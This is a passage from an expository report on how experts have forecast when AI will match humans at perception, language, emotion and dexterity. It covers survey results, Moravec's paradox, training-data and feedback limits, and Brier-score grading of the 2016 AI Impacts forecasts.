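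Zhang and colleagues also went back to the people who had answered in 2016 to see whether their opinions had changed. Only 41 of them dated their tasks a second time. Their forecasts as a group had not changed significantly, but those who named years gave longer waits in 2019 than in 2016. The group is too small to settle the matter, but its answers don't suggest that individual researchers had become more optimistic.

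Some of the tasks had changed too. The essay was for a high-school class in 2016 but was a ten-page college essay in 2019, which may be why its date moved later. The LEGO robot had to use general-purpose hardware in 2016 but could use specialised hardware in 2019, which should have made its date earlier. The tasks' short names stayed almost the same, so comparing dates across the surveys requires comparing the full descriptions first.

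### The small shift between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts made only minor edits to its tasks between 2016 and 2022 and none between 2022 and 2023, so its surveys are more comparable. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier between those surveys and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

Because the surveys were fourteen months apart, moving a date one year earlier shortened the expected wait by about two years. For example, a task that researchers expected in 2032 was ten years away in 2022. If the 2023 respondents expected it in 2031, it was then eight years away.

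Many of the dates couldn't have moved much earlier. If researchers already expect a task within four years, its date can move forward by four years at most. McKinsey's date for language understanding could move by thirty years because it was originally so late. The shifts varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of two years. Some of the eleven delays are probably noise from the smaller 2022 sample. Others may have come from tasks that researchers had expected very soon but that AI still couldn't do, since each year without success pushes the remaining probability later.

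In 2016 researchers gave AI at least even odds of doing 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. In 2023 they gave it those odds for 30 of the same tasks. The two exceptions were proving publishable theorems, whose expected date moved from 2059 to 2045, and working out the laws of a virtual world, whose date moved from 2031 to 2035. In the second task the machine has to experiment, for example with a ball in a simulated room, and then write down the equations that govern the ball's motion. The expected wait for this task fell by less than three years between 2016 and 2023.

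Grace and colleagues write that all but four of the full list of 39 tasks were likely within ten years, but then name six that were expected to take longer. If the list of six is correct, 33 tasks were likely by 2033. Four of the six were among the seven tasks that AI Impacts had just added, so the share of tasks that researchers expect soon depends partly on which tasks the organisers choose.

### The missing emotional tasks

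The organisers twice added tasks to the 2016 list, but none of the new tasks was emotional or social. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues added tasks such as winning a hacking competition, driving a car better than the median person and assembling an IKEA chair. AI Impacts' seven additions in 2023 were wiring a house, fine-tuning a language model, fixing a security flaw, building a payment website, replicating a machine learning paper, writing a new one and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

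Zhang and colleagues say they wanted milestones that had clear criteria for success, were easy to understand, might fall within AI researchers' expertise, and would reveal something important about progress. An emotional task could easily reveal something important, but its success would be hard to define. Judges can check whether a chair stands up, but they may disagree about whether a machine has comforted someone. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of comforting people. Leaving out emotional tasks is reasonable for a survey of this kind, but it means the lists favour abilities that are easy to test.

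Phone banking, which has to be done without annoying customers, is the closest substitute for a task about emotion. Among people who named years, its date moved from 2022 to 2027 between the first two surveys, while the date for translation moved by only one year. This is weak evidence that researchers had come to see the emotional part of the job as the difficult part, because only 16 people in the first survey and 26 in the second gave dates for phone banking, the wording changed from "feasible" to "achieved", and a clerk's work also involves many unusual requests. A machine could also avoid annoying customers by being quick and accurate, without noticing anyone's mood.

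The bestselling novel is a less obvious candidate. A novelist has to describe feelings convincingly and produce them in readers, which resembles what McKinsey calls social and emotional output. But the novelist doesn't have to work out how a particular reader feels or respond to that reader, so a machine could write a moving book and still fail to detect that the person talking to it was upset.

AI Impacts also asked about a few whole occupations, including retail sales, which involves constant contact with people. The 2016 respondents expected machines to do it better and more cheaply than humans by 2031. McKinsey's experts, writing in 2017, didn't expect machines to read emotions as well as the median person until 2037, going by the date in McKinsey's chart. The two groups may have disagreed about emotion, or the AI researchers may have thought that a shop can do without it, because a cheap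 machine that knows every product could outsell a more sympathetic human. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. Grace and colleagues also found that the median wait for retail sales was about 10 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 20 among those who had studied in North America, although these two groups almost agreed about truck driving.

The 2023 respondents also named occupations that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Many respondents apparently named work close to their own. Social work and counselling were not among the top five categories, so there is little sign that most AI researchers see emotional work as the final obstacle. The healthcare answers are ambiguous, though, because a respondent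 might have been thinking of a nurse's sympathy or a surgeon's manual skill.

These surveys don't give a date for emotion. Researchers expect AI to do 33 of 39 tasks by 2033, but the surveys give no reason to think that reading and answering emotion are among the 33, or that emotion will come later. They therefore can't confirm McKinsey's estimates of 2030 to 2033 for emotion, even though researchers have grown more confident about translation and novels.

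### Asking for a share of tasks instead

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people at random in the summer of 2018 at ICML, IJCAI (a broader AI conference) and a joint conference on human-level AI. Of the 406 who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey. It covered every distinct task that humans are currently paid to do, which includes emotional work without having to describe it, and asked what percentage of these tasks AI systems could feasibly do at present, in five years and in ten years.

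The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. This method covers emotional work that a list of tasks might leave out, since calming an angry customer and comforting a patient are both paid tasks. Unlike the AI Impacts list, it also uses the same standard in all its forecasting questions, which is performance at or above the level of a typical human.

But the answers don't show which tasks respondents expected machines to take over first. Someone who said 60% in ten years might have expected machines to take over nearly all office work and no care work, or some of each. The question also doesn't specify how to count tasks. Answering the phone and tuning a church organ are each one task, although far more people spend their days on the first. Few people could list all the tasks that humans are paid to do, so most respondents must have relied on a general impression.

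These impressions seem to have been rough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked when AI systems would be able to do half of all human tasks, and the median answer for a 50% chance was ten years. The answers to the first question imply seven and a half years, if the share rises steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten. Respondents at the human-level AI conference also gave earlier dates than the others, with less uncertainty, so the results depend on which conferences the organisers chose.

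Perhaps the most surprising result is how little the respondents thought AI could already do. In 2017 McKinsey had estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities taking up about half of all working hours. A year later, the median respondent thought AI could do about a fifth of human tasks. Hours and tasks are different units, and McKinsey counted robots and other machinery that the researchers may not have had in mind. Even so, a gap this large suggests that forecasts for the next ten years can differ widely simply because forecasters disagree about what machines can do now.

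## Why would perception, language and emotion arrive at different times?

The best-known explanation for why AI abilities arrive at different times is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with skills people find easy, such as seeing and moving. It helps explain why software could solve olympiad mathematics problems before any robot had hands as good as a child's. But it explains some kinds of perception poorly and gives little guidance on emotion. Abilities also differ in how much people have recorded of them and how easily anyone can check the results, and these differences explain more. They also suggest that emotion won't arrive on a single date, because comforting someone by text message takes different abilities from comforting them in person.

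### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals that saw badly or moved clumsily starved or got eaten, so hundreds of millions of years of selection improved the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement. These parts work without conscious effort, so seeing and moving seem easy. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people find it hard simply because they aren't yet good at it. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from around 1999, he estimated that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes a calculation that a few hundred suitably wired neurons could do in milliseconds.

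By this reasoning, machines should master arithmetic and logic first, language later, and perception and movement last. Emotion is harder to place. Noticing that another animal is angry is an old and useful skill, so machines should master it late, but talking about anger can't be older than language, so that should come earlier.

### Robots matched to animal brains

Moravec turned his comparison with animals into dates by estimating how much computing power a brain is worth. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its circuits well. It looks for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his own work on robot vision that one such detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, which gives

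1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuits, so he put it at roughly 100 million MIPS. He then asked when robots would have computers equal to the brains of various animals. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, raised the power requirements and gave later dates.

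| Robot's level | What it could do | MIPS, about 1999 | Date, about 1999 | MIPS, 2003 | Date, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Simple chores, if its program covers every contingency | 5,000 | 2010 | 10,000 | 2020 |
| Mouse | Learn from success and failure | 100,000 | – | 300,000 | about 2033 |
| Monkey | Rehearse actions in a simulated world that includes people's feelings | 5 million | – | 10 million | about 2043 |
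| Human | Abstract and generalise | 100 million | 2040 | 300 million | about 2053 |

Reasoning comes last in this table, although Moravec's paradox is that reasoning is easy for machines, because he was estimating when robots would be able to use their reasoning in the world. A medical diagnosis program of the time needed a doctor to examine the patient, type in the symptoms and carry out the treatment, because the program's symbols meant nothing without a person to interpret them. Moravec expected robots to model feelings before they could reason abstractly. If someone asked a monkey-level robot why there were candles on the table, it could reply that it had put them there because its owner likes candlelit dinners.

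Language models didn't follow this sequence. They could discuss candlelit dinners and many abstract subjects before anyone had built a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

Moravec also kept postponing his date for the lizard-level robot. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected enough computing power for reptile-like machines within a decade. Around 1999 he expected the robots by 2010, and in 2003 he expected them by 2020, so the wait grew from ten years to eleven and then to seventeen.

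His hardware forecasts were much more accurate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the power of a human brain in the 2020s. He put the brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, puts it at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶, similar to the speed of one H100, a chip widely used for AI. An H100 costs far more than the $1,000 computer Moravec had in mind, but robot builders have had more than enough computing power to match a lizard's brain for years.

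Moravec thought that if robots had enough computing power and still lacked some animal skill, researchers would have to find out what brains have that computers don't. He saw no evidence of any such missing principle. Robots may instead lack something more ordinary, such as a record of what hands feel.

### Does the paradox predict anything?

Ege Erdil's essay, written while he worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, strengthens Moravec's argument. Moravec thought the older parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. Erdil points out that the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes of information, whereas describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. The genome therefore can't specify what each connection does. Evolution must instead have shaped the brain's general layout, its basic instincts and its way of learning.

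A thirty-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so on Erdil's figures a brain uses between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations to learn what an adult knows. The largest AI systems already use at least that much computing and far more data. Erdil concludes that where people are still better, the brain must have better learning methods. He expects to find these methods in skills that are both evolutionarily old and important for survival. Communication is old too, but he thinks natural selection did little to improve it before human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the others communicate badly.

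Erdil's rule of thumb is that machines should master a skill early if the best people are far better at it than the median person after the same amount of training. He reasons that selection tends to make everyone good at a skill, so people should differ little in skills that have been under heavy selection. He therefore expects automation to reach mathematics, software engineering, novel writing and parts of management before plumbing, car repair and surgery.

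One reader of the essay objected that gymnasts and basketball players are vastly better than everyone else at moving. Another replied that walking and running are ancient skills but gymnastics isn't, and that an ordinary thirty-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only four and a half times the record. The rule is hard to apply to emotion because comforting people has no equivalent of a marathon time.

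Erdil's order is nearly the opposite of the one AI researchers gave in 2016, when they expected machines to fold laundry decades before writing a bestselling novel. He had the advantage of writing in late 2024, after chatbots had become fluent. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) noted that language models could solve mathematics olympiad problems at gold-medal level but could not write down the answer with a pencil. Physical Intelligence builds software for robots, so it has an interest in presenting physical tasks as the hard part, but the contrast fits Erdil's prediction.

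Perception fits Moravec's paradox less well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that people stopped citing computer vision as an example of the paradox after about 2012, when programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Vision is one of the oldest skills, yet this breakthrough came years before fluent chatbots. In 2017, McKinsey also rated perception at the human median and language below it, the opposite of the order the paradox predicts.

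A defender of the paradox could reply that naming the object in a photograph is a small part of seeing. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, from around 2020, supports this, describing machines as far from human-like perception. It notes that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving system misread a stop sign, and that people can guess where a caller is standing from the background noise. The primer and McKinsey's 2017 rating can both be right, since the rating covered only what paid work requires. The paradox may hold for perception as a whole, but forecasters usually date narrower tasks, and it has already failed for at least one of those.

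Narayanan's broader objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would require a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers don't discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and they make little progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If they leave out both groups, whatever is hard for people will seem to be easy for machines. This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, but it doesn't explain why, among the tasks researchers do care about, handling objects has been so much harder than writing.

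### Knowledge that people can't put into words

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge "tacit". One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns by reading about how a car works. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) applies the idea to the history of computers. Programmers had to write down every step, so they could automate only the work that someone could explain.

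By this argument, computers would handle payroll and algebra early, and perception, intuition and emotion late, because people can't fully explain how they recognise a face, sense that a business deal is bad or notice that a friend is upset. Language would also come late, because speakers follow many rules they can't state.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more specific case against the AI programs of the time. He argued that they left out three things people do when they think. People keep a vague awareness of a whole situation without examining each part, tell what is essential from what is incidental, and cope with ambiguity without first removing it. A chess player who feels that one side of the board looks weak is doing at least the first of these. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought that programmers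 could handle only the two that don't need these abilities. He thought progress in the other two would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing example.

Much of this argument does not apply to machine learning. A programmer can give software many correctly labelled pictures and let it adjust itself until it gets the labels right, without having to explain how to recognise a cat. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, recalls in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that speech recognition improved radically when engineers discarded their explicit models of the sounds in each language, and that image labelling improved when they stopped programming in rules about outlines and shading. The experts' stated rules had been limiting performance, as Polanyi might have expected.

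Dreyfus was therefore right about the programs he criticised, at least about perception, but wrong that progress needed an entirely different sort of computer. Neural networks borrow some ideas from the brain and run on ordinary digital chips.

Once machines could learn from examples, tacit knowledge no longer helped much to explain the order in which capabilities arrive. Perception, language, intuition and emotion all depend on it, so it gives no reason for one to come before another. The order depends instead on whether the knowledge leaves examples a machine can learn from. A car can record how a driver steers, but most of what a potter's fingers feel in the clay goes unrecorded.

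### What people have recorded

Brooks thinks machines learned speech, images and text because people had already found ways of recording them for one another. In the twentieth century, telephone engineers worked out how much of a voice they could discard before the listener stopped understanding. If a person can follow what remains, it must contain everything needed to understand the words, so a learning system can start from that reduced signal. Cameras and writing similarly keep what people need to understand images and language.

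People have never developed a comparable way to record, send and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure. Brooks describes a demonstration in the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, where a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, fumbling and dropping matches, although she could still see what she was doing and feel with the rest of her hand. A robot that learns only from video has to learn the task without the information her fingertips gave her.

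In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot training data. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data he knew of, made by people steering robots through tasks by remote control, came to about one year. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but it is much less reliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

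Goldberg points out that at the current rate it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as there is text. But the rate could rise, so this isn't a forecast. If robots collected one year of data this year and the amount doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines sorting parcels for paying customers, although that data may not help much with other tasks, such as laundry.

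For emotion, the supply of examples varies by task. Novels, letters and advice columns contain an enormous amount of writing about feelings, so a system trained on text has seen many replies to grieving people. Private context is much scarcer. A woman may know that her brother is furious when he says he's "fine" because she has heard him say it for twenty years, and probably nobody has written that down. A machine could therefore learn to write a decent letter of condolence long before it could tell how a particular person is feeling.

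The data explanation fits the early success with images and text and the slow progress with touch, but it doesn't explain why machines took so long to become fluent. The web already held a vast amount of text in 2005, but fluent chatbots came much later, so something else must have been missing.

### What software can check

A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. In mathematics and programming, software can check a formal proof or run a program against tests. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such checks may be the real limit on machine reasoning in other fields, since no system can write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately which ones are good. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) likewise says forecasters should consider the cost of getting reward signals, meaning feedback on whether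 an attempt succeeded.

By this reasoning, games, mathematics and programming should come first and emotional support close to last. If a machine sends a consoling reply to someone whose father has died, it might take weeks to find out whether the message helped. The recipient might thank the machine only out of politeness. Asking people to rate replies gives a quicker answer, but they may prefer a flattering reply to a useful one.

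The feedback and evolutionary explanations both predict early success in mathematics, though for unrelated reasons, so that success can't show which is right. Handling objects is a slightly better test. A camera can check whether a robot has folded a shirt, so the feedback explanation suggests that laundry should be easier to learn than consoling someone. The evolutionary explanation doesn't suggest this, because folding laundry and reading a face both involve old skills. But each attempt with a real shirt takes time and can damage something, so a robot can't practise as quickly or safely as a chess program, even when checking is easy.

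No program can decide whether an essay is good, but language models still get feedback because they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of existing text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. This teaches a system to write as people write, including about feelings, but not to tell which of two kind replies would help a particular person more. The lack of feedback about what helps may therefore do little to stop machines from matching the median person at emotional output, but it may make it harder for them to become better than the people they learned from.

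### Hardware, mistakes and money

For decades, AI researchers needed far more computing power for vision than for reasoning. According to Moravec's 2003 article, AI laboratories used computers of about 1 MIPS from the 1970s until around 1990. Reasoning and game-playing programs performed at a modest human level on these machines, which encouraged the belief that only better software was needed. Serious analysis of a single image, however, took hours. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI.

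Hardware helps explain why image recognition came before fluent language. Narayanan notes that scientists had most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s but didn't start running them on graphics chips until around 2012. The networks that recognised objects then were small compared with the later ones that could hold a conversation. This also helps explain McKinsey's 2017 rating, because hardware was by then powerful enough for object recognition but not for fluent language.

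Faster computers don't help if they cost too much for the job. Moravec calculated that a mobile robot's computer could at best replace a driver earning about $10 an hour, while time on a supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour. Nobody would have bought a robot that needed a supercomputer, even if it had worked perfectly.

Buyers also tolerate fewer mistakes from a robot than from a chatbot. In Moravec's experience, customers wanted six months without trouble, and they rejected robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot. A person who gets a clumsy paragraph from a chatbot can ask for another one, so a company can sell a writing system that still makes frequent mistakes. Some emotional work allows as little room for error as robotics, since a bad reply to a suicidal caller could lead to a death. Low tolerance for mistakes affects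 adoption more than feasibility, but adoption also affects feasibility. Goldberg describes how Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's sorting machines improve using data they collect as they work, with people helping when they get into difficulty. Developers can't collect such data where mistakes are too dangerous for early use.

Money can shorten some of these delays. Brooks estimates that investors are putting hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps many billions, into training humanoid robots, much of it on learning from video. Scientific American reports that in March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called what remained "a few-years-away problem". Six months later, Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Nvidia sells chips used to train these robots, and Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so neither man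 is a neutral judge. Brooks gives the more detailed argument. If he is right about touch, spending more on video won't help much, but investing in touch sensors might.

### Abilities that wait for other abilities

Emotion could also come late because it depends on other abilities. McKinsey's primer describes machine empathy as a distant prospect, partly because it requires reading faces and tones of voice, and machine perception was still unsolved. It adds that even people often misread emotions. Some call centres, though, were already using software to detect angry or worried callers and send them to the right queue.

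A lot of emotional work involves no faces or voices. Someone who writes to a helpline gives the reader only words, so a machine that answers needs language but not sight or hearing. For such tasks, emotional reasoning could arrive with language or soon afterwards.

McKinsey's revised dates fit this idea. In 2023 its experts brought the date for language forward the most, followed by emotional reasoning and output, then emotional sensing, and left perception unchanged. One would expect this if reasoning about emotions and responding to them rely mostly on language, while sensing them relies partly on sight and hearing. This isn't strong evidence, because sensing already had the earliest date of the three emotional capabilities and so had less room to move earlier.

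Moravec's paradox gives no reason for these dates to move together. If reading other people's feelings is hard for AI because it is an ancient human skill, better chatbots shouldn't bring it much closer. The two explanations mostly stop conflicting if they apply to different tasks, with evolution explaining why reading a face is hard and dependence on language explaining why answering a sad letter is easier. A forecaster who gives one date for "emotion" has to ignore one of these explanations.

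Claims that one capability depends on another can also be wrong. Brooks says researchers had long expected language to require experience of the physical world, because they thought a system that had never seen or touched a cup would not know what "cup" means. Alan Turing had suggested in 1948 that a learning machine should be allowed to roam the countryside. Language models became fluent without such experience, which surprised most researchers, including Brooks. Anyone who argues that emotional reasoning must wait for perception should be able to explain why the same argument failed for language.

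Narayanan suggests that reasoning itself may depend on older skills. Moravec thought that human reasoning works only because unconscious knowledge of the world supports it, but still expected reasoning to be easy for machines. Narayanan suspects that reasoning can't be separated from this knowledge, and that machines will therefore reason well about chess, where the rules are complete, but much less well about law or medicine. He admits that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough could come at any time. Success in mathematics is only weak evidence against his view, because mathematics also has exact rules.

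### Brooks's four children

Brooks has his own list of what machines lack. In 2005, The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported that he wanted robots to recognise objects like a toddler and use their hands like a six-year-old. Kurzweil Library's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* reported that he had four goals by 2007, which he later explained in detail in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*.

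- **Object recognition of a two-year-old.** The child can tell that an oddly shaped chair is a chair and that a rock will do as a seat, and can recognise giraffes after seeing one drawing.
- **Language understanding of a four-year-old.** The child follows a conversation among several people, knows who is being addressed, and copes with noise, unfamiliar accents and unfinished sentences.
- **Manual dexterity of a six-year-old.** The child can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks and safely pick up a cat.
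- **Social understanding of an eight-year-old.** The child knows that other people have their own beliefs and wishes, and can work out what they are.

The ages show when children have these abilities. Brooks doesn't give dates for machines or claim that they will follow the same order. A sceptic could still naturally expect that order, because an eight-year-old's social understanding uses the other abilities, at least when people meet in person. That order would put emotion last, and McKinsey's 2023 dates put it close to last.

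Machines haven't followed the children's order closely. They can write fluently about subjects far beyond a four-year-old, but Brooks's standard for language also includes tone of voice, gaze and knowing when not to interrupt. Dexterity seems to be the furthest behind. In 2025 Brooks wrote that no human-like robot hand had shown much general dexterity, and that videos of robots doing one task well shouldn't persuade anyone otherwise.

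He doesn't want tests for any of the four goals, because he thinks researchers would train systems that pass the tests but lack the underlying ability. He would rather have informed people judge a machine after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. This guards against mistaking a narrow success for a general one, but it leaves his goals as hard to check as McKinsey's ratings.

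Brooks describes a well-known test of social understanding. A child and another person see a toy elephant in box A, and then the other person leaves the room. The experimenter moves the elephant to box B and asks the child where the person will look for it when they return. A child who understands that other people can have false beliefs answers "box A". A machine could answer the same question from a written story even if it couldn't see which box the elephant was in or notice that someone had left the room.

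## How well have dates for separate capabilities held up?

In 2016, researchers predicted for AI Impacts when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They judged the overall pace of the next six years about right, but were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Since then, forecasters have mostly expected language, coding and mathematics to improve more slowly than they did. By contrast, most of the dates predicted for driverless cars and household robots passed before the machines arrived. Many of these verdicts are open to argument, because whether a machine has reached a milestone can depend on how the milestone is worded.

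### How to score a date

The grader first has to resolve the milestone, which means judging whether machines have reached it. The grader can then compare this verdict with the probability that the forecaster gave. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave 90% to something that didn't happen scores 0.81. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages 0.25 has done no better than someone who answers "50%" to everything.

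Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 dates for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey's definition of feasibility gave labs up to a year to build a system, so he compared what labs had publicly done by then with the probabilities for a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey.

For phone banking, the median answers were a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within six. Levermore rounded down to 10%, the last probability reached by 5.5 years. He judged that no machine could yet do the job, so the forecast scored (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If he had judged that one could, the same forecast would have scored 0.81.

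Rounding down helped the forecast's score in this case. A straight line between the two answers gives a 43% chance at 5.5 years, which would have scored 0.19. But rounding down hurts the scores of forecasts for tasks that machines had already done, and the two effects nearly cancel over all 32 tasks. The researchers average 0.21 with Levermore's method and would average 0.22 with straight lines.

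### The 2016 dates, graded in 2023

Levermore judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. He then stretched or shrank every predicted waiting time to check whether the researchers would have scored better by being more cautious or more optimistic.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
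| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

The actual forecasts did best, so the researchers don't seem to have been consistently too early or too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion by comparing each median date with the year he thought the task was achieved. He counted six dates that were too early and six too late, although his table contains eight that were too early if misses of a year or less are included. Only one task fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that a machine would beat the best human Angry Birds players by then, and none had.

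These scores depend on only a few verdicts. Levermore first decided that AI could not explain its moves in a computer game, then changed his mind after a reader pointed to ChatGPT. That change raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.21. He marked the high-school history essay as unmet, but later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released that same month, could write one. Counting the essay as met would have raised the average again, to 0.24. The gap between the scores for the actual forecasts and the slightly stretched or shrunk ones is about the size of one changed verdict.

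### Did the researchers know the order?

Researchers could predict the overall pace of progress correctly without knowing which tasks AI would master first. To test whether they knew the order, Levermore gave each task the date they had forecast for a different task. These shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the original forecasts' 0.21, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest.

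He ran only one shuffle, though, and it was an unlucky one. His table implies that the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and that roughly one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the researchers did. Machines had done four of the eight tasks that the researchers gave at least an even chance of being feasible by the cut-off, and six of the 24 they thought less likely. The success rate was higher for the tasks they rated likelier, at 50% against 25%, but with so few tasks, changing two or three verdicts could erase the difference.

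Giving every task a 28% chance, which is about the researchers' average, would have scored 0.22. Nearly all of their success therefore came from judging the overall pace. They had not distinguished much between the tasks, since the median predicted wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32.

The mostly new group that AI Impacts surveyed in the summer of 2022 did far worse on the same tasks. Nine tasks on Alexander's list happened earlier than the group's median dates, and none happened later. The group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 would mean no relationship.

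Machines had already done some of these tasks when the survey went out. Respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the program Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. They may have assumed that a question about a finished task was really about something harder. That explanation doesn't apply to the five tasks that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those tasks had ranged from four to ten years.

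Alexander suspects that respondents choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, whatever year it is. In 2016 they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away and middling ones five to ten years away, and in 2022 they did much the same. The median shift in their dates between the surveys was three years later, compared with six years if they had given the same waiting times again and zero if they had kept their original dates. On this account, the 2016 group did well partly because its usual waiting times happened to fit the following six years.

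### When the wording decides the verdict

Several of the 2023 verdicts were close, and some now look out of date. The disagreements are mostly about which humans the machine has to match, what it may have learned beforehand, and what conditions it works in.

**Translation.** Both graders marked this as unmet in 2023. Levermore's evidence was thin. He had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did, and he knew of an organisation that still paid bilingual students to translate. One reader replied that AI usually beat him between English and Italian, except on idioms. The milestone only requires AI to match a fluent person with no skill in translation, but one of the three friends had taken a university course in it. Language models have improved a lot since then, so machines have very probably passed this test for widely used languages.

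**Accented speech.** The survey's milestone was transcribing accented speech in a noisy environment as well as a typical person. Both graders counted it as met in 2022 because of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system. OpenAI had found Whisper close to professional transcribers, a higher standard than the survey's, but a reader who tried it on a noisy recording with several accents thought it did worse than a typical person would. The verdict was reasonable for clear speech but premature for noisy environments. Later systems make it easier to defend, but a proper regrading would need ordinary listeners and machines to transcribe the same noisy recordings.

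**Phone banking.** Both graders marked this milestone as unmet. The hardest part to check is whether the machine annoys customers more than a human would. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and admitted that the jobs weren't redundant. This is evidence against one bank's system, but not against what the best lab could build in a year. The milestone is best left open until someone compares how callers react to a leading system and to human clerks.

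**Recognising an object from one picture.** This was also unmet in 2023, and the usual demonstrations don't show whether current systems can do it. A current model that recognises a platypus has probably seen many labelled pictures of platypuses in training, whereas the survey's task allowed only one picture. A fair test would need an object that didn't exist when the model was trained. Current systems might well pass such a test.

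**Writing a sorting program.** Both graders counted this as done in 2021. The system was supposed to be "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but OpenAI's Codex, which writes code, had learned from public programs that included the sorting method in question. Levermore argued that the restriction applied to the request, not the training. A grader who disagrees would have to mark the milestone as unmet, even though AI now writes far more difficult programs. The milestone was presumably meant to test whether a machine could work out an algorithm for itself, and Codex's success doesn't settle that.

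Whether the StarCraft milestone was met depends on what "best human players" means. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players, but it won only two of three games against the champion Serral, who was playing under heavy restrictions. Levermore first counted the milestone as met, then decided that the phrase meant the very best players and reversed his verdict. Another reader objected that DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and that without this limit it could probably have beaten anyone. The reversal did not change the Brier score, because the forecast was 50%.

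### Go and the dating of intuition

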